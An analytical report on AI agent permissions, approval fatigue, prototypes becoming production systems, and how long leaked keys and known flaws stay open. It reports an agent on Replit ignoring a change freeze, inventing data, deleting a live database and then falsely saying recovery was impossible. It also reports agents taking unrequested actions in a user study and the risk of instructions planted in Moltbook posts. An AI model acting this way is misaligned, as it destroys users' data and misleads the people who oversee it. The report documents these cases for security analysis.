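An independent study found much higher rates of refusal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

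Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, had nothing else to do, and finished all 18 decisions in under two and a half minutes on average. More than a third of the prompts should have been refused, which probably kept people alert, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one. Yan's participants were also reluctant to object when an action seemed helpful, and 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight without being asked.

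Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "always ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. These rules were far stricter than the broad ones Claude Code users set, but the participants had not faced a long run of prompts before choosing them. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action. Yan did not assign everyone in the rule-setting group at random, so this difference calls for some caution, but it suggests that people who insist on being asked can still approve excessive actions.

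The content of a prompt also affects the answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several versions of an approval request. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests (66 of 120) with a conventional prompt and 24.2% (29 of 120) with the most informative version. The most informative version also slightly reduced approval of legitimate requests, from 91.7% to 85.8%. In that study, most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the evidence that the final redesign helped further was inconclusive.

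Coding agents usually give users little information when asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. An experienced developer can often judge such a command, but even an expert can't tell what a script contains from its name. Some approvals that look like the result of fatigue may come from people who read the prompt but couldn't tell what the command would do.

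### Earlier research on warnings

Many phone users overlooked permission requests long before coding agents existed. *Android Permissions* surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory, at a time when Android listed an app's permissions at installation and let people accept all of them or none. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Just 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. The study did not follow people over time, so it can't show that repetition caused their inattention or poor understanding.

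*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a working week. Attention fell during the week and partly recovered between days. In a further three-week experiment, participants saw permission warnings while installing phone apps. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower when the design of the warning kept changing. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw changing warnings still behaved safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time (Fox School of Business, *Tuning out security warnings*). This is better evidence of habituation than Anthropic's experiment because it tracked the same people over time and varied the warning. It also suggests that the effect can be moderate when warnings appear less often than a coding agent's prompts.

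The longest record of individual behaviour with AI agents comes from code review, in which a person examines a proposed change before it enters a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

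The agents may also have improved, and reviewers who approve more and comment less could be responding sensibly to better code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. A reviewer can take hours over a change, but a permission prompt holds up the agent until someone answers, so the pressure to approve quickly is probably stronger with prompts.

### A new default and the old rules

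Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called purposefully conservative. On 14 August, the company began using the automated check by default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default later.

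As with GitHub's 2023 change to its workflow tokens, the new default left many earlier choices in place. It did not override a different setting that a user or administrator had pinned. Some users who had chosen another default received a one-time offer to switch, which they could decline. A developer who had set every session to start with prompts off could therefore keep doing so.

Claude Code also leaves the old rule files unchanged. While the automated check is on, it ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, such as the one for Python, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the check. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. The ignored rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

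This can surprise a careful developer in particular. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the developer might switch to manual approval before letting an agent work on the production database. If the settings file still contains a rule from the prototype that allows Python commands, the agent will run them without the automated check or a prompt.

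## When does a prototype turn into production?

A developer who switches to manual approval before touching the production database has to know which database is live. In many agent projects, the test system becomes the live one gradually, and nobody could name the day it happened. A few colleagues try the prototype, somebody loads real records so that its answers look right, and people begin to rely on it. Because there is never a decision to launch, nobody reviews the controls that the builder skipped.

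How often this happens is unclear. The closest figures come from *AlphaEval* (2026), which surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Nineteen (70.4%) leave testing to developers as a side task, and seven (25.9%) have no explicit criteria for judging their agents. The survey was small and covered the quality of agents' work, not their permissions. Still, a company without criteria for judging its agents probably has no set time for checking their keys either.

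A larger survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), is more reassuring. It drew on 306 practitioners, 86 of them with deployed agents, and on 20 interviews. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), it found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Many teams therefore limit their agents on purpose. But a cap on steps does not limit what each step can do, and at PocketOS a single request deleted the database.

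Prototypes reach live use without a check in three main ways. A system set up for testing may gradually gain users and data, as with the support-ticket agent. An owner may go live with settings copied from a tutorial or sample file meant for a quick trial. Or the platform may make building and publishing a single step, so an app can be on the public internet as soon as it works.

### The Replit deletion

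In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's description. The app was for SaaStr, his online community and events business for software founders. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates his first blog post about the experiment to 12 July. By the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes and invented data but, according to Tom's Hardware, still liked the tool overall. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

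Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The freeze consisted only of those messages, because Replit had no setting to enforce one. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands.

The commands reached real records because Replit's default at the time was to give each app a single database for both testing and live use. SaaStr admits it never suspected this. So on Lemkin's side, the missing separation was a mistake rather than a shortcut.

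The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and SaaStr did get its data back. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery, and partly blames the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation.

SaaStr says it was still building the app after more than 100 hours of work. There had been no launch, when someone might have asked what the agent could access. The test database became a production database once it held real records, which a single import can add.

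Other Replit customers ended up in the same position because people were using their apps. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the owner of a game with active players described "walking on eggshells" at every update, because a bug could ruin someone's progress. Another poster's first suggestion was to ask the agent to consider the differences between development and production. That may help, but it relies on the agent following an instruction, as Lemkin's freeze did.

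### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, as NDTV reports. Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad announced four changes:

- Replit would create separate development and production databases automatically and restrict the agent to development by default.
- A planning mode would let users discuss ideas with the agent without any risk to code or data.
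- Restoring an earlier state of the project, including its database, would take one click.
- The agent would be able to consult Replit's own documentation.

Only the separate databases would have prevented the deletion. Better rollback shortens the recovery. Planning mode lets users talk to the agent without changing anything, though SaaStr doubts that it can enforce a freeze.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation of development and production databases as a beta release, but it is now standard for new apps. According to Replit's current documentation, publishing an app automatically creates a production database if the development database contains data. The agent can edit only the development database, but when the user publishes, Replit applies any structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables.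 If the agent removes a column during testing and the user publishes without noticing, the column and its contents could therefore disappear from the live system too.

Older apps have moved to the new arrangement more slowly. SaaStr had understood that Replit would move existing apps automatically, but according to the documentation, owners of older development databases have to turn on a production database themselves in the publishing settings. Replit also provides instructions for checking whether a published "remix", a copy of someone else's app, still uses the original app's development database. An owner who never checks may have live users on a test database that belongs to another project.

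### Moltbook's missing access rules

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, opened on 27 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of the code. Four days after the launch, the cloud security company Wiz contacted Schlicht about a flaw its researchers had found within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes the flaw and the repair.

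Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. With Supabase, a website's code can query the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a key that anyone can read in the page's source. This is safe if the owner has turned on row-level security, a set of rules that set which rows of each table a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave every visitor the powers of an administrator.

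About 4.75 million records were readable, including 4,060 private conversations and login tokens for 1.5 million agents. An attacker could have used the tokens to post as any of those agents. Far fewer people than agents were affected, because about 17,000 people owned all 1.5 million. Wiz also counts 35,000 email addresses, 29,631 of them in a table of sign-ups for a forthcoming product. The rest are too few to cover all 17,000 owners, so many of the owners' records must have lacked an address or duplicated one in that table.

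Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the first tables 83 minutes later. The researchers kept finding more flaws. At 00:31 they could still edit any post on the site, which they confirmed by changing one. An attacker could have used the same access to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes and secured the last table at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

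Moltbook fixed its own database very quickly, but the fix did not cancel the OpenAI keys that some agents had sent each other in private messages. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly also found the hole, independently of Wiz, and others may have found it without reporting it.

Unlike Lemkin's app, Moltbook had a launch day, but it seems that nobody was responsible for checking the database settings before then. Schlicht may never have known that the rules were missing, in which case this was another mistake and not a shortcut. A check before launch would have caught the problem either way, and the speed with which Wiz found it suggests that the check could have been quick.

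### OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw is a free assistant, first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, that runs on its owner's computer and can manage email, calendars and messaging accounts. The owner controls it through a component called the gateway, which has a page that opens in a browser. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the gateway by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The project recommended an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere, but many owners put the gateway directly on the public internet.

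Two settings that made sense on a private computer became dangerous once outsiders could reach the gateway. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traced both through the project's code. Until 26 January 2026, the gateway accepted connections without a password or token if its owner had not set one. It also trusted any connection that seemed to come from its own machine. When owners placed a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, in front of the gateway, every visitor appeared to come from the proxy's local address, so the gateway treated strangers as the owner.

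MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages for an AI assistant on 25 January. Anyone who got into one could read the assistant's full conversation history and its configuration file, which held keys for AI services and chat accounts. The researcher typed requests into the chat window and obtained root access inside the container where the assistant ran. Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway to see who was looking for such pages, and the first probes arrived within minutes.

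It is much harder to say how many installations were really open. Censys found about 1,000 reachable installations in late January and 21,639 by 31 January, less than a week later, but most required a token. According to HackingPassion, O'Reilly's early search found more than 1,800 control pages and identified eight with no authentication. The large numbers in headlines count gateways reachable from the internet, including those that require authentication.

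The later counts also disagree. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) put the total above 135,000 on 12 February. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found roughly 500,000, of which more than 15,000 could be taken over by a known method. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) used Censys data to count 63,070 on 31 March, all of which had responded to a probe that day, and reported a sharp fall since February. The eightfold gap between the two late-March counts must come mostly from differences in method, so these counts together can't establish a trend.

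The developers corrected both settings on 26 January, a day after the discovery that MITRE describes. Moltbook's owner could repair its single database for everybody, but OpenClaw's fix protected only those who installed it. SecurityScorecard, a security ratings company, found 40,214 reachable installations in a study published on 9 February. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review of that study from an OpenClaw guide, notes that 39.5% still carried the Clawdbot name and 38.5% the interim name Moltbot. The review treats both groups as older than the fixes. That is doubtful for some Moltbot installations, since the project adopted that name on 27 January, a day after the fixes, but the Clawdbot ones had probably not been updated for about two weeks.

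In May, ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* cited estimates that 65,000 to 180,000 servers were still reachable. The number that lacked adequate authentication is unknown.

### Settings copied from a sample

Researchers disagreed about whether OpenClaw was exposed to the internet by default. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard said that it listened on every network connection, including the public internet. Censys said that it listened only locally. They were describing different installations. The ordinary one listens locally, while the ready-made script for Docker, which runs programs in containers, makes OpenClaw listen more widely.

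According to OpenClaw, the wider setting is needed for a browser on the same computer to reach the gateway inside the container. This does little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented cloud server with a public address, the same script can open the gateway to everyone. A firewall may not prevent this, because traffic to a container can bypass the usual rules. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives separate instructions for blocking that traffic.

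As a prototyping shortcut, the sample code in a quick-start guide from E2B, a company that runs temporary cloud computers for agents, switches off the check that makes an owner approve each new browser. If the developer has not chosen a token, the code uses "my-gateway-token", which any reader of the guide also knows. The guide gives code further down the page for restoring the browser check "after initial testing".

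As written, the sample is fairly safe because the temporary computer shuts down after an hour. It would become less safe if a developer extended that hour or pasted the same settings into a permanent server. The assistant would work just as well, and nothing would prompt the developer to scroll down to the second block.

OpenClaw has since made such copying less risky. The current version ignores the setting that disables the browser check and will not start with placeholder tokens from published examples. The documentation does not list which tokens are blocked.

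We have to infer how many people go live with copied settings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard found the exposed installations concentrated at large hosting companies and took this as a sign that people were reusing insecure set-ups. That is plausible, but a scan of the internet would find mostly cloud servers anyway, because they usually have public addresses and home computers usually don't.

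### Building and publishing in one step

On some platforms, the user describes an app and receives a working web address. Red Access, an Israeli security company, searched for apps and other material made with four such services: Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. It found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some of the tools made apps public by default. Most of these are ordinary web apps built with AI, not agents with their own keys, but their builders skipped the same step.

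The examples included summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital. Axios checked several apps itself, and those it confirmed included one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

The platforms objected. Masad said that Replit users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click, and that public apps are supposed to be reachable. Base44 said that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Both companies are right that a public app is not in itself a leak. But the setting helps only users who know that their app is public. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubted that everyone who now builds apps could learn to think about access.

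### How many prototypes become risky?

People use these tools because they can publish quickly. A founder can put an idea in front of customers the same afternoon and drop it if nobody cares. One app that Red Access found was a plan for a couple's holiday in Belgium, with hotel and dinner reservations. A formal security review of it would have been absurd. Even Lemkin kept using Replit, citing "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). Wiz, which sells security products, argues in its Moltbook report against slowing such work down and would rather have the tools set safe defaults.

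Most prototypes are probably abandoned without hurting anyone, and the share that become risky is unknown. Published estimates depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covered live apps that use Supabase, the service behind Moltbook. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined apps' source code for missing checks on who may do what.

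| Source | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Red Access, in Axios | Sensitive corporate data open to the public | About 1.3% |
| Symbiotic Security | At least one critical flaw | 16% |
| *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* | Broken access control | 64% |
| Symbiotic Security | At least one flaw of any severity | 98% |

Even the lowest figure is uncertain. PPC Land, relaying WIRED's report on the same research, says the 5,000 apps had essentially no security controls and close to 2,000 of them exposed private data, which would put the share nearer 0.5%. Red Access and Symbiotic Security both sell security products and gain from alarming results, though Axios independently confirmed that at least some of the leaks were real.

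All of these percentages exclude prototypes that never left their builder's computer, so they overstate the risk of starting a prototype. The two scans of live apps also miss internal tools such as the support-ticket agent, which a scan of the public internet would never find.

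## How long do leaked keys and known flaws stay open?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long agents keep access they don't need. The closest evidence concerns keys leaked by accident, security flaws a scanner has already reported, and code its author marked as temporary. Researchers can track these over time because a program can recognise them. Excess access is harder to spot, since a key that allows 40 operations can look the same as one that allows two.

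### How many keys people leak

The largest count of leaked keys comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. The company, which sells software for finding and managing secrets, scans public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub. It found about 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 commits, 34% more than a year earlier. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The total includes keys that no longer worked and others that GitGuardian could not test.

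MCP configuration files accounted for 24,008 of the secrets. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of these (8.8%) worked when it found them. About 14% of the working ones were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can give anyone who has them direct access to the data. GitGuardian partly blames official set-up guides that show the key written into the file, much as E2B's quick-start guide for OpenClaw included a ready-made token. MCP is too new for us to tell from these files how long such keys keep working.

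Commits that named Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret 3.2% of the time in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This does not show that the tool caused the difference. People who use it may be newer to programming or build projects that connect to more outside services, and GitGuardian does not report adjusting for either. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits for much of the year, so each one had more text that could contain a secret.

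Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 in December, about the same as for commits written by people alone. The finding that Claude Code leaks secrets at twice the usual rate therefore describes part of 2025 better than it describes the tool today. The 3.2% average is hard to reconcile with these monthly figures, because it equals 32 per 1,000 and an average cannot exceed the highest month.

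GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. The internal figure probably comes from its customers, as a similar figure did in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), and companies that buy a secrets scanner may not be typical. Internal repositories may also be larger, and a repository with one key counts the same as one with a hundred. GitGuardian's explanation is that developers are less careful where outsiders can't look, and that secrets they mean to remove "later" pile up. If so, many of these secrets are prototyping shortcuts.

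### Testing the same keys again

GitGuardian has better evidence on how long keys last, because it has repeatedly tested a group of leaked secrets that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% did in January 2026. Some of GitGuardian's headlines apply the 64% to all secrets leaked in 2022, which is a much larger claim, since many leaked secrets do not work even on the day someone finds them.

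The two tests allow a rough estimate of how quickly old keys are revoked. Of every 100 keys in the original group, about 70 worked at the first retest and 64 at the second, a year later. Owners, or the services that issued the keys, had therefore revoked about 9% of the working keys in that year (64 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.914 remained). If the same share were revoked every year, half of the remaining keys would be gone in roughly eight years (ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.914) ≈ 7.7).

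This half-life is only an illustration, because it rests on two rounded numbers and assumes a constant rate. If the true figures were 69.5% and 64.5%, which would also fit GitGuardian's wording, the half-life would be more than nine years. The rate has not been constant either. Between the middle of 2022 and January 2025, about 30% of the group's keys were revoked, or roughly 13% a year. Revocation therefore seems to have slowed as the keys aged, probably because the keys that were easiest to revoke went first. The rate could also change overnight if, for example, a large provider cancelled all its old keys at once.

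GitGuardian also reports that 77% of keys leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% for 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. Nearly a quarter of the newest keys had stopped working within about a year, while the older groups differ from each other much less. The data support the claim that a key which survives its first year or two is likely to last for several more, but they don't support a precise lifetime, because each group contains different keys leaked by different people.

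A key that still works is also not always a permanent safety gap, since it may belong to an abandoned project. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets carry little risk because they only give access to test systems or trivial data. The retest did not record what the other keys give access to or whether their original purpose had ended. GitGuardian sells a remedy for long-lived keys, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

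### What happens when someone tells the owner

University researchers Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement on live websites in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched the code that about 10 million websites sent to visitors' browsers in September 2025. They then tested candidate keys for 14 services with harmless requests, such as asking Amazon's cloud which account a key belongs to. They found 1,748 working keys, which appeared on 9,804 websites.

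The researchers checked how long the keys had been public by searching for the first 15 characters of each one in archived copies of the same pages, going back up to five years. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The longest exposure was 60 months, which is as far back as the search went.

The 12-month average could be too high or too low. A search on one date is more likely to find a key that stays online for three years than one that someone removes after a week, so the sample over-represents long exposures. The average for all keys that ever appear on a website may well be shorter. But every key in the sample was still online when the researchers found it, so the average total exposure for those keys is longer than 12 months.

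Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites fell 50%, from 1,405 to 706. Without a warning, only about 10% had disappeared in the first month, so the emails helped. But the number of keys that still worked fell only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' tests. Many owners had removed the key from the page without deactivating it, so anyone who had already copied it or found it in an archived version of the page could still use it.

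Of the original 1,175 keys, 660 (56%) still worked on day 172. The number visible on websites had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. The researchers think developers had re-exposed keys by accident. This is plausible, because 62% of the keys found in JavaScript files were in bundles assembled by a build tool. If a developer deletes a key from the finished bundle but not from the settings that the build tool reads, the next release puts it back.

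Some owners also misjudged what their key allowed. A developer of firmware for a radio transmitter that many manufacturers use in drones and toys first told the researchers that the exposed GitHub key could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the key had full access, and promptly revoked it. PocketOS made a similar mistake about its Railway token but discovered it only after the deletion.

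### How long known flaws stay in software

Veracode, which sells security testing, tracks how long known flaws stay open in its customers' software. Its scanners report a flaw, and a later scan shows whether it is still there. Veracode calls a flaw security debt once it has been open for more than a year, and critical debt if it is also severe and easy to exploit. Its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers 1.6 million applications.

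| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical debt | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Time until half of flaws are fixed | 252 days | 243 days |

The figures for organisations sound worse than they are, because a company counts if just one of its applications has one old flaw. A bank with 500 applications will almost certainly count, however careful it is. The share also rises if companies test more of their software, which Veracode believes they are doing. The figure for applications is a better guide, although it covers only those that had been in testing for at least a year.

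The last row shows that repairs became slightly faster in the year that debt increased. This seems to contradict the better-known claim, announced by Veracode (2025) in February, that the average time to fix a flaw had risen 47% in five years, from 171 days to 252.

That comparison may mix two different measures. In Veracode's *State of Software Security 2025* (2025), 252 days is also the half-life of a flaw, the time owners take to fix half of all flaws, counting those still open. The 171 days is an average from the tenth edition, for which the research firm Cyentia Institute analysed the data. Cyentia's summary of that edition, *State of Software Security, Vol. 10*, reports that the median time to fix had stayed at 59 days for a decade, while a growing number of very old flaws pulled up the average. Fix times may have lengthened since 2020, but with the median and average so far apart,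 the 47% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

The half-life is also a poor guide to how long the oldest flaws stay open. Veracode's figures show 42% of flaws still open after one year, 28% after two and 10% after five. If owners kept fixing flaws at the pace of the first 243 days, those figures would be about 35%, 12% and 0.5%. The longer a flaw has been open, the less likely anyone is to fix it in the next month, and the same seems true of leaked keys. Owners don't fix critical flaws much faster either. In the 2025 edition, the half-life of critical flaws was only about a month shorter than that of other flaws.

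Veracode excluded scans that appeared to fix thousands of flaws at once from these measurements, because many came from developers who had scanned the wrong files and then the right ones. A tiny number of these scans would otherwise have accounted for more than a tenth of all fixes.

The main limitation of Veracode's data is that they don't show whether a flaw began as a shortcut. About two-thirds of critical debt is in third-party code, such as open-source libraries, so the company's developers inherited those flaws rather than creating them through a shortcut. Most of the rest is in code the company wrote itself, but a scanner can't detect whether the author knew about the problem at the time. The data do measure how long organisations live with a known problem, whatever its origin.

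### How a backlog grows while repairs get faster

Debt can rise even when a team works quickly. In an invented example, a team starts with 100 known flaws. Each month, its scanner finds 20 more and the team has time to fix 15. After a year, the team has fixed 180 flaws but has 160 open.

How old those flaws get depends on which ones the team fixes first. Suppose it always starts with the newest, because the code is fresh in everyone's mind. It fixes three-quarters of new flaws within a month, so its typical repair time looks excellent. But it never fixes the original 100, and it leaves five more open every month. After two years, 220 flaws are open, and 160 of them are more than a year old. If the team had started with the oldest instead, it would also have 220 open flaws, but all of them would have arrived in the last 11 months, so none would count as security debt by Veracode's definition.

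Veracode puts the median organisation's capacity at around 10% of its flaws a month. A team that fixes a constant percentage fixes more flaws as its backlog grows, until it fixes as many as arrive. With 20 new flaws a month and a 10% rate, the backlog stops growing at 200 open flaws, because 10% of 200 is 20. Veracode's argument that backlogs inevitably grow when organisations find flaws faster than they fix them is right for a team that fixes a constant number each month instead.

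Veracode's breakdown by application suggests a lower fix rate, about 4.4% a month for the median application. The table starts each case with 100 open flaws and adds 20 a month. At the 4.4% rate, the backlog would level off at about 455 flaws.

| What the team fixes each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 flaws | 160 | 220 | 400 |
| 10% of open flaws | 172 | 192 | 200 |
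| 4.4% of open flaws | 248 | 334 | 431 |

All of these depend on how fast new flaws arrive. If a coding agent lets the team write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, 40 new flaws arrive each month instead of 20. The backlog of the team that fixes 10% then levels off at 400, and the team that can fix only 15 falls behind by 25 a month instead of five. Likewise, a company that creates 20 agent keys a month but can review only 15 will accumulate unreviewed keys at a rate of five a month.

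Veracode's data don't show whether AI has raised the number of flaws, because code isn't labelled by author. The Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) makes the same point about the year's increase in high-risk flaws.

### Problems that coding agents leave behind

Some AI coding tools leave their names and email addresses in a project's history. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these to identify 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each commit to find problems it introduced, then looked for the same problems in the project's latest version.

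Of the 464,900 problems tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. That rate is far lower than for leaked keys, but most of these problems are much less serious. Nearly nine in ten were code smells, untidy patterns that make software harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Only 4.7% concerned security. The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

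About 23% of the problems more than nine months old were still present, close to the 21% or so of those less than three months old. If developers had fixed them at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would be left. It looks as though developers fix most of these problems soon or not at all, although the older groups also came from earlier tools and partly from different projects. In one project, a developer fixed a careless error handler within hours. In another, the coding agent Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in December 2024, which can leave a program waiting forever. The problem was still there when the researchers checked.

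Liu and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, so most new prototypes would not have qualified. They tracked only AI-written changes, so they can't tell us whether problems in human-written code last longer. When they checked a sample by hand, their method had correctly judged whether a problem survived in about 85% of cases.

### Code that its author marked as temporary

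The best evidence that programmers planned to come back and fix a shortcut is the comments they leave in their code, such as "TODO", "FIXME" or "this is just a quick hack". Researchers call the code behind such comments self-admitted technical debt. Leaked keys and scanner reports don't show whether anyone had such a plan. The task "narrow key after pilot" in the support-ticket example is the same kind of note as these comments, but kept in a task list instead of the code.

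Potdar and Shihab began this line of research in 2014 with a study of four large open-source projects. As *FIXME* (2022) recounts, they found such comments in up to 31% of a project's files, and developers later removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of them. More experienced developers wrote most of the comments, and time pressure did not predict their number. This suggests that hurried beginners are not the only ones who leave temporary code behind.

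Later studies found higher removal rates. According to *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021), Bavota and Russo found a rate of about 57% across a larger set of projects. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2017), by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, found an average of 74.4% across five projects. In those projects, the median comment lasted between about 18 and 172 days, while the averages ran from 82 to 613 days. The averages are so much higher because a minority of comments lasted a very long time, and earlier work had found some that were more than ten years old.

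These numbers are better than those for leaked keys. Developers removed most of the temporary code, often within six months, and the person who had written the comment was usually the one who removed it. The last point is less encouraging when people change jobs, as the developer of the support-ticket agent did.

But a comment can disappear without anyone fixing the problem. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, re-examined the same five projects. After cleaning the data, they counted 3,727 comments, of which developers had removed 2,243 (60%). The share removed ranged from 31% in Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, to 85% in Log4j, a logging tool. They then examined 1,691 removals to see what had happened to the method, the block of code that each comment described.

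| What happened to the code | Removals | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers deleted the whole file or class | 500 | 30% |
| Developers deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Developers deleted only the comment | 176 | 10% |
| Developers changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Fewer than half of the removals therefore came with a change to the code in question. Some of those changes clearly did what the comment had asked. In the Tomcat web server, for example, someone removed code that a developer had marked "TODO: Remove this before release". Other changes may have been unrelated work on the same method. In most of the 736 cases where the code itself was deleted, the temporary part seems to have disappeared by chance, because the project no longer needed the surrounding code. Deleting only the comment was sometimes reasonable, such as when an earlier change had already solved the problem.

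Allowing for false alarms, such as comments that developers had only moved or reworded, roughly a quarter of all the comments ended with someone changing the code they described. This estimate assumes that the comments Zampetti and colleagues did not examine in detail had similar outcomes. The projects are also mature, open-source and written in Java, with many contributors who can read each other's comments, whereas a company's internal prototype may have one reader, or none after its developer leaves.

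When a developer happens to delete a file, any quick hack in it is gone, but if the file contained a key, the service that issued the key continues to accept it. GitGuardian saw this with software package stores that companies had left open to the internet. About 18% of one kind were offline within weeks of its scan, but some of the keys they had exposed still worked. If the software company in the example shuts down its support-ticket agent, the note about narrowing the key's permissions will be lost, and the administrator key will still allow all 40 operations.

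## Why does nobody come back to remove the shortcut?

A shortcut can outlast its purpose for five reasons: the person who knew about it leaves, nobody owns the account the agent uses, removing it might break something, other work comes to depend on the extra access, or the team that would have to remove it gets little of the benefit. The best evidence comes from developers who stored keys in code, because a scanner can show them the exact line and researchers can then ask why it is still there. Researchers don't seem to have asked developers the same question about overly broad access.

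### What developers say when a scanner stops them

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) examines an unnamed American software company with more than a thousand developers. The company's scanner blocks code from entering the shared repository if it appears to contain a password or key. The developer can then remove the secret, abandon the change or override the warning. Between June 2019 and May 2020, developers overrode 51.4% of the warnings.

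Many developers who overrode the scanner's warning had good reason to. The researchers wrote to 451 developers who had overridden a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. Fifty said the scanner had flagged something that was not a credential, such as a dummy password in a test. Another 41 said the credential was real, and of these, 16 had already removed it, nine intended to, and 16 said they would not remove it.

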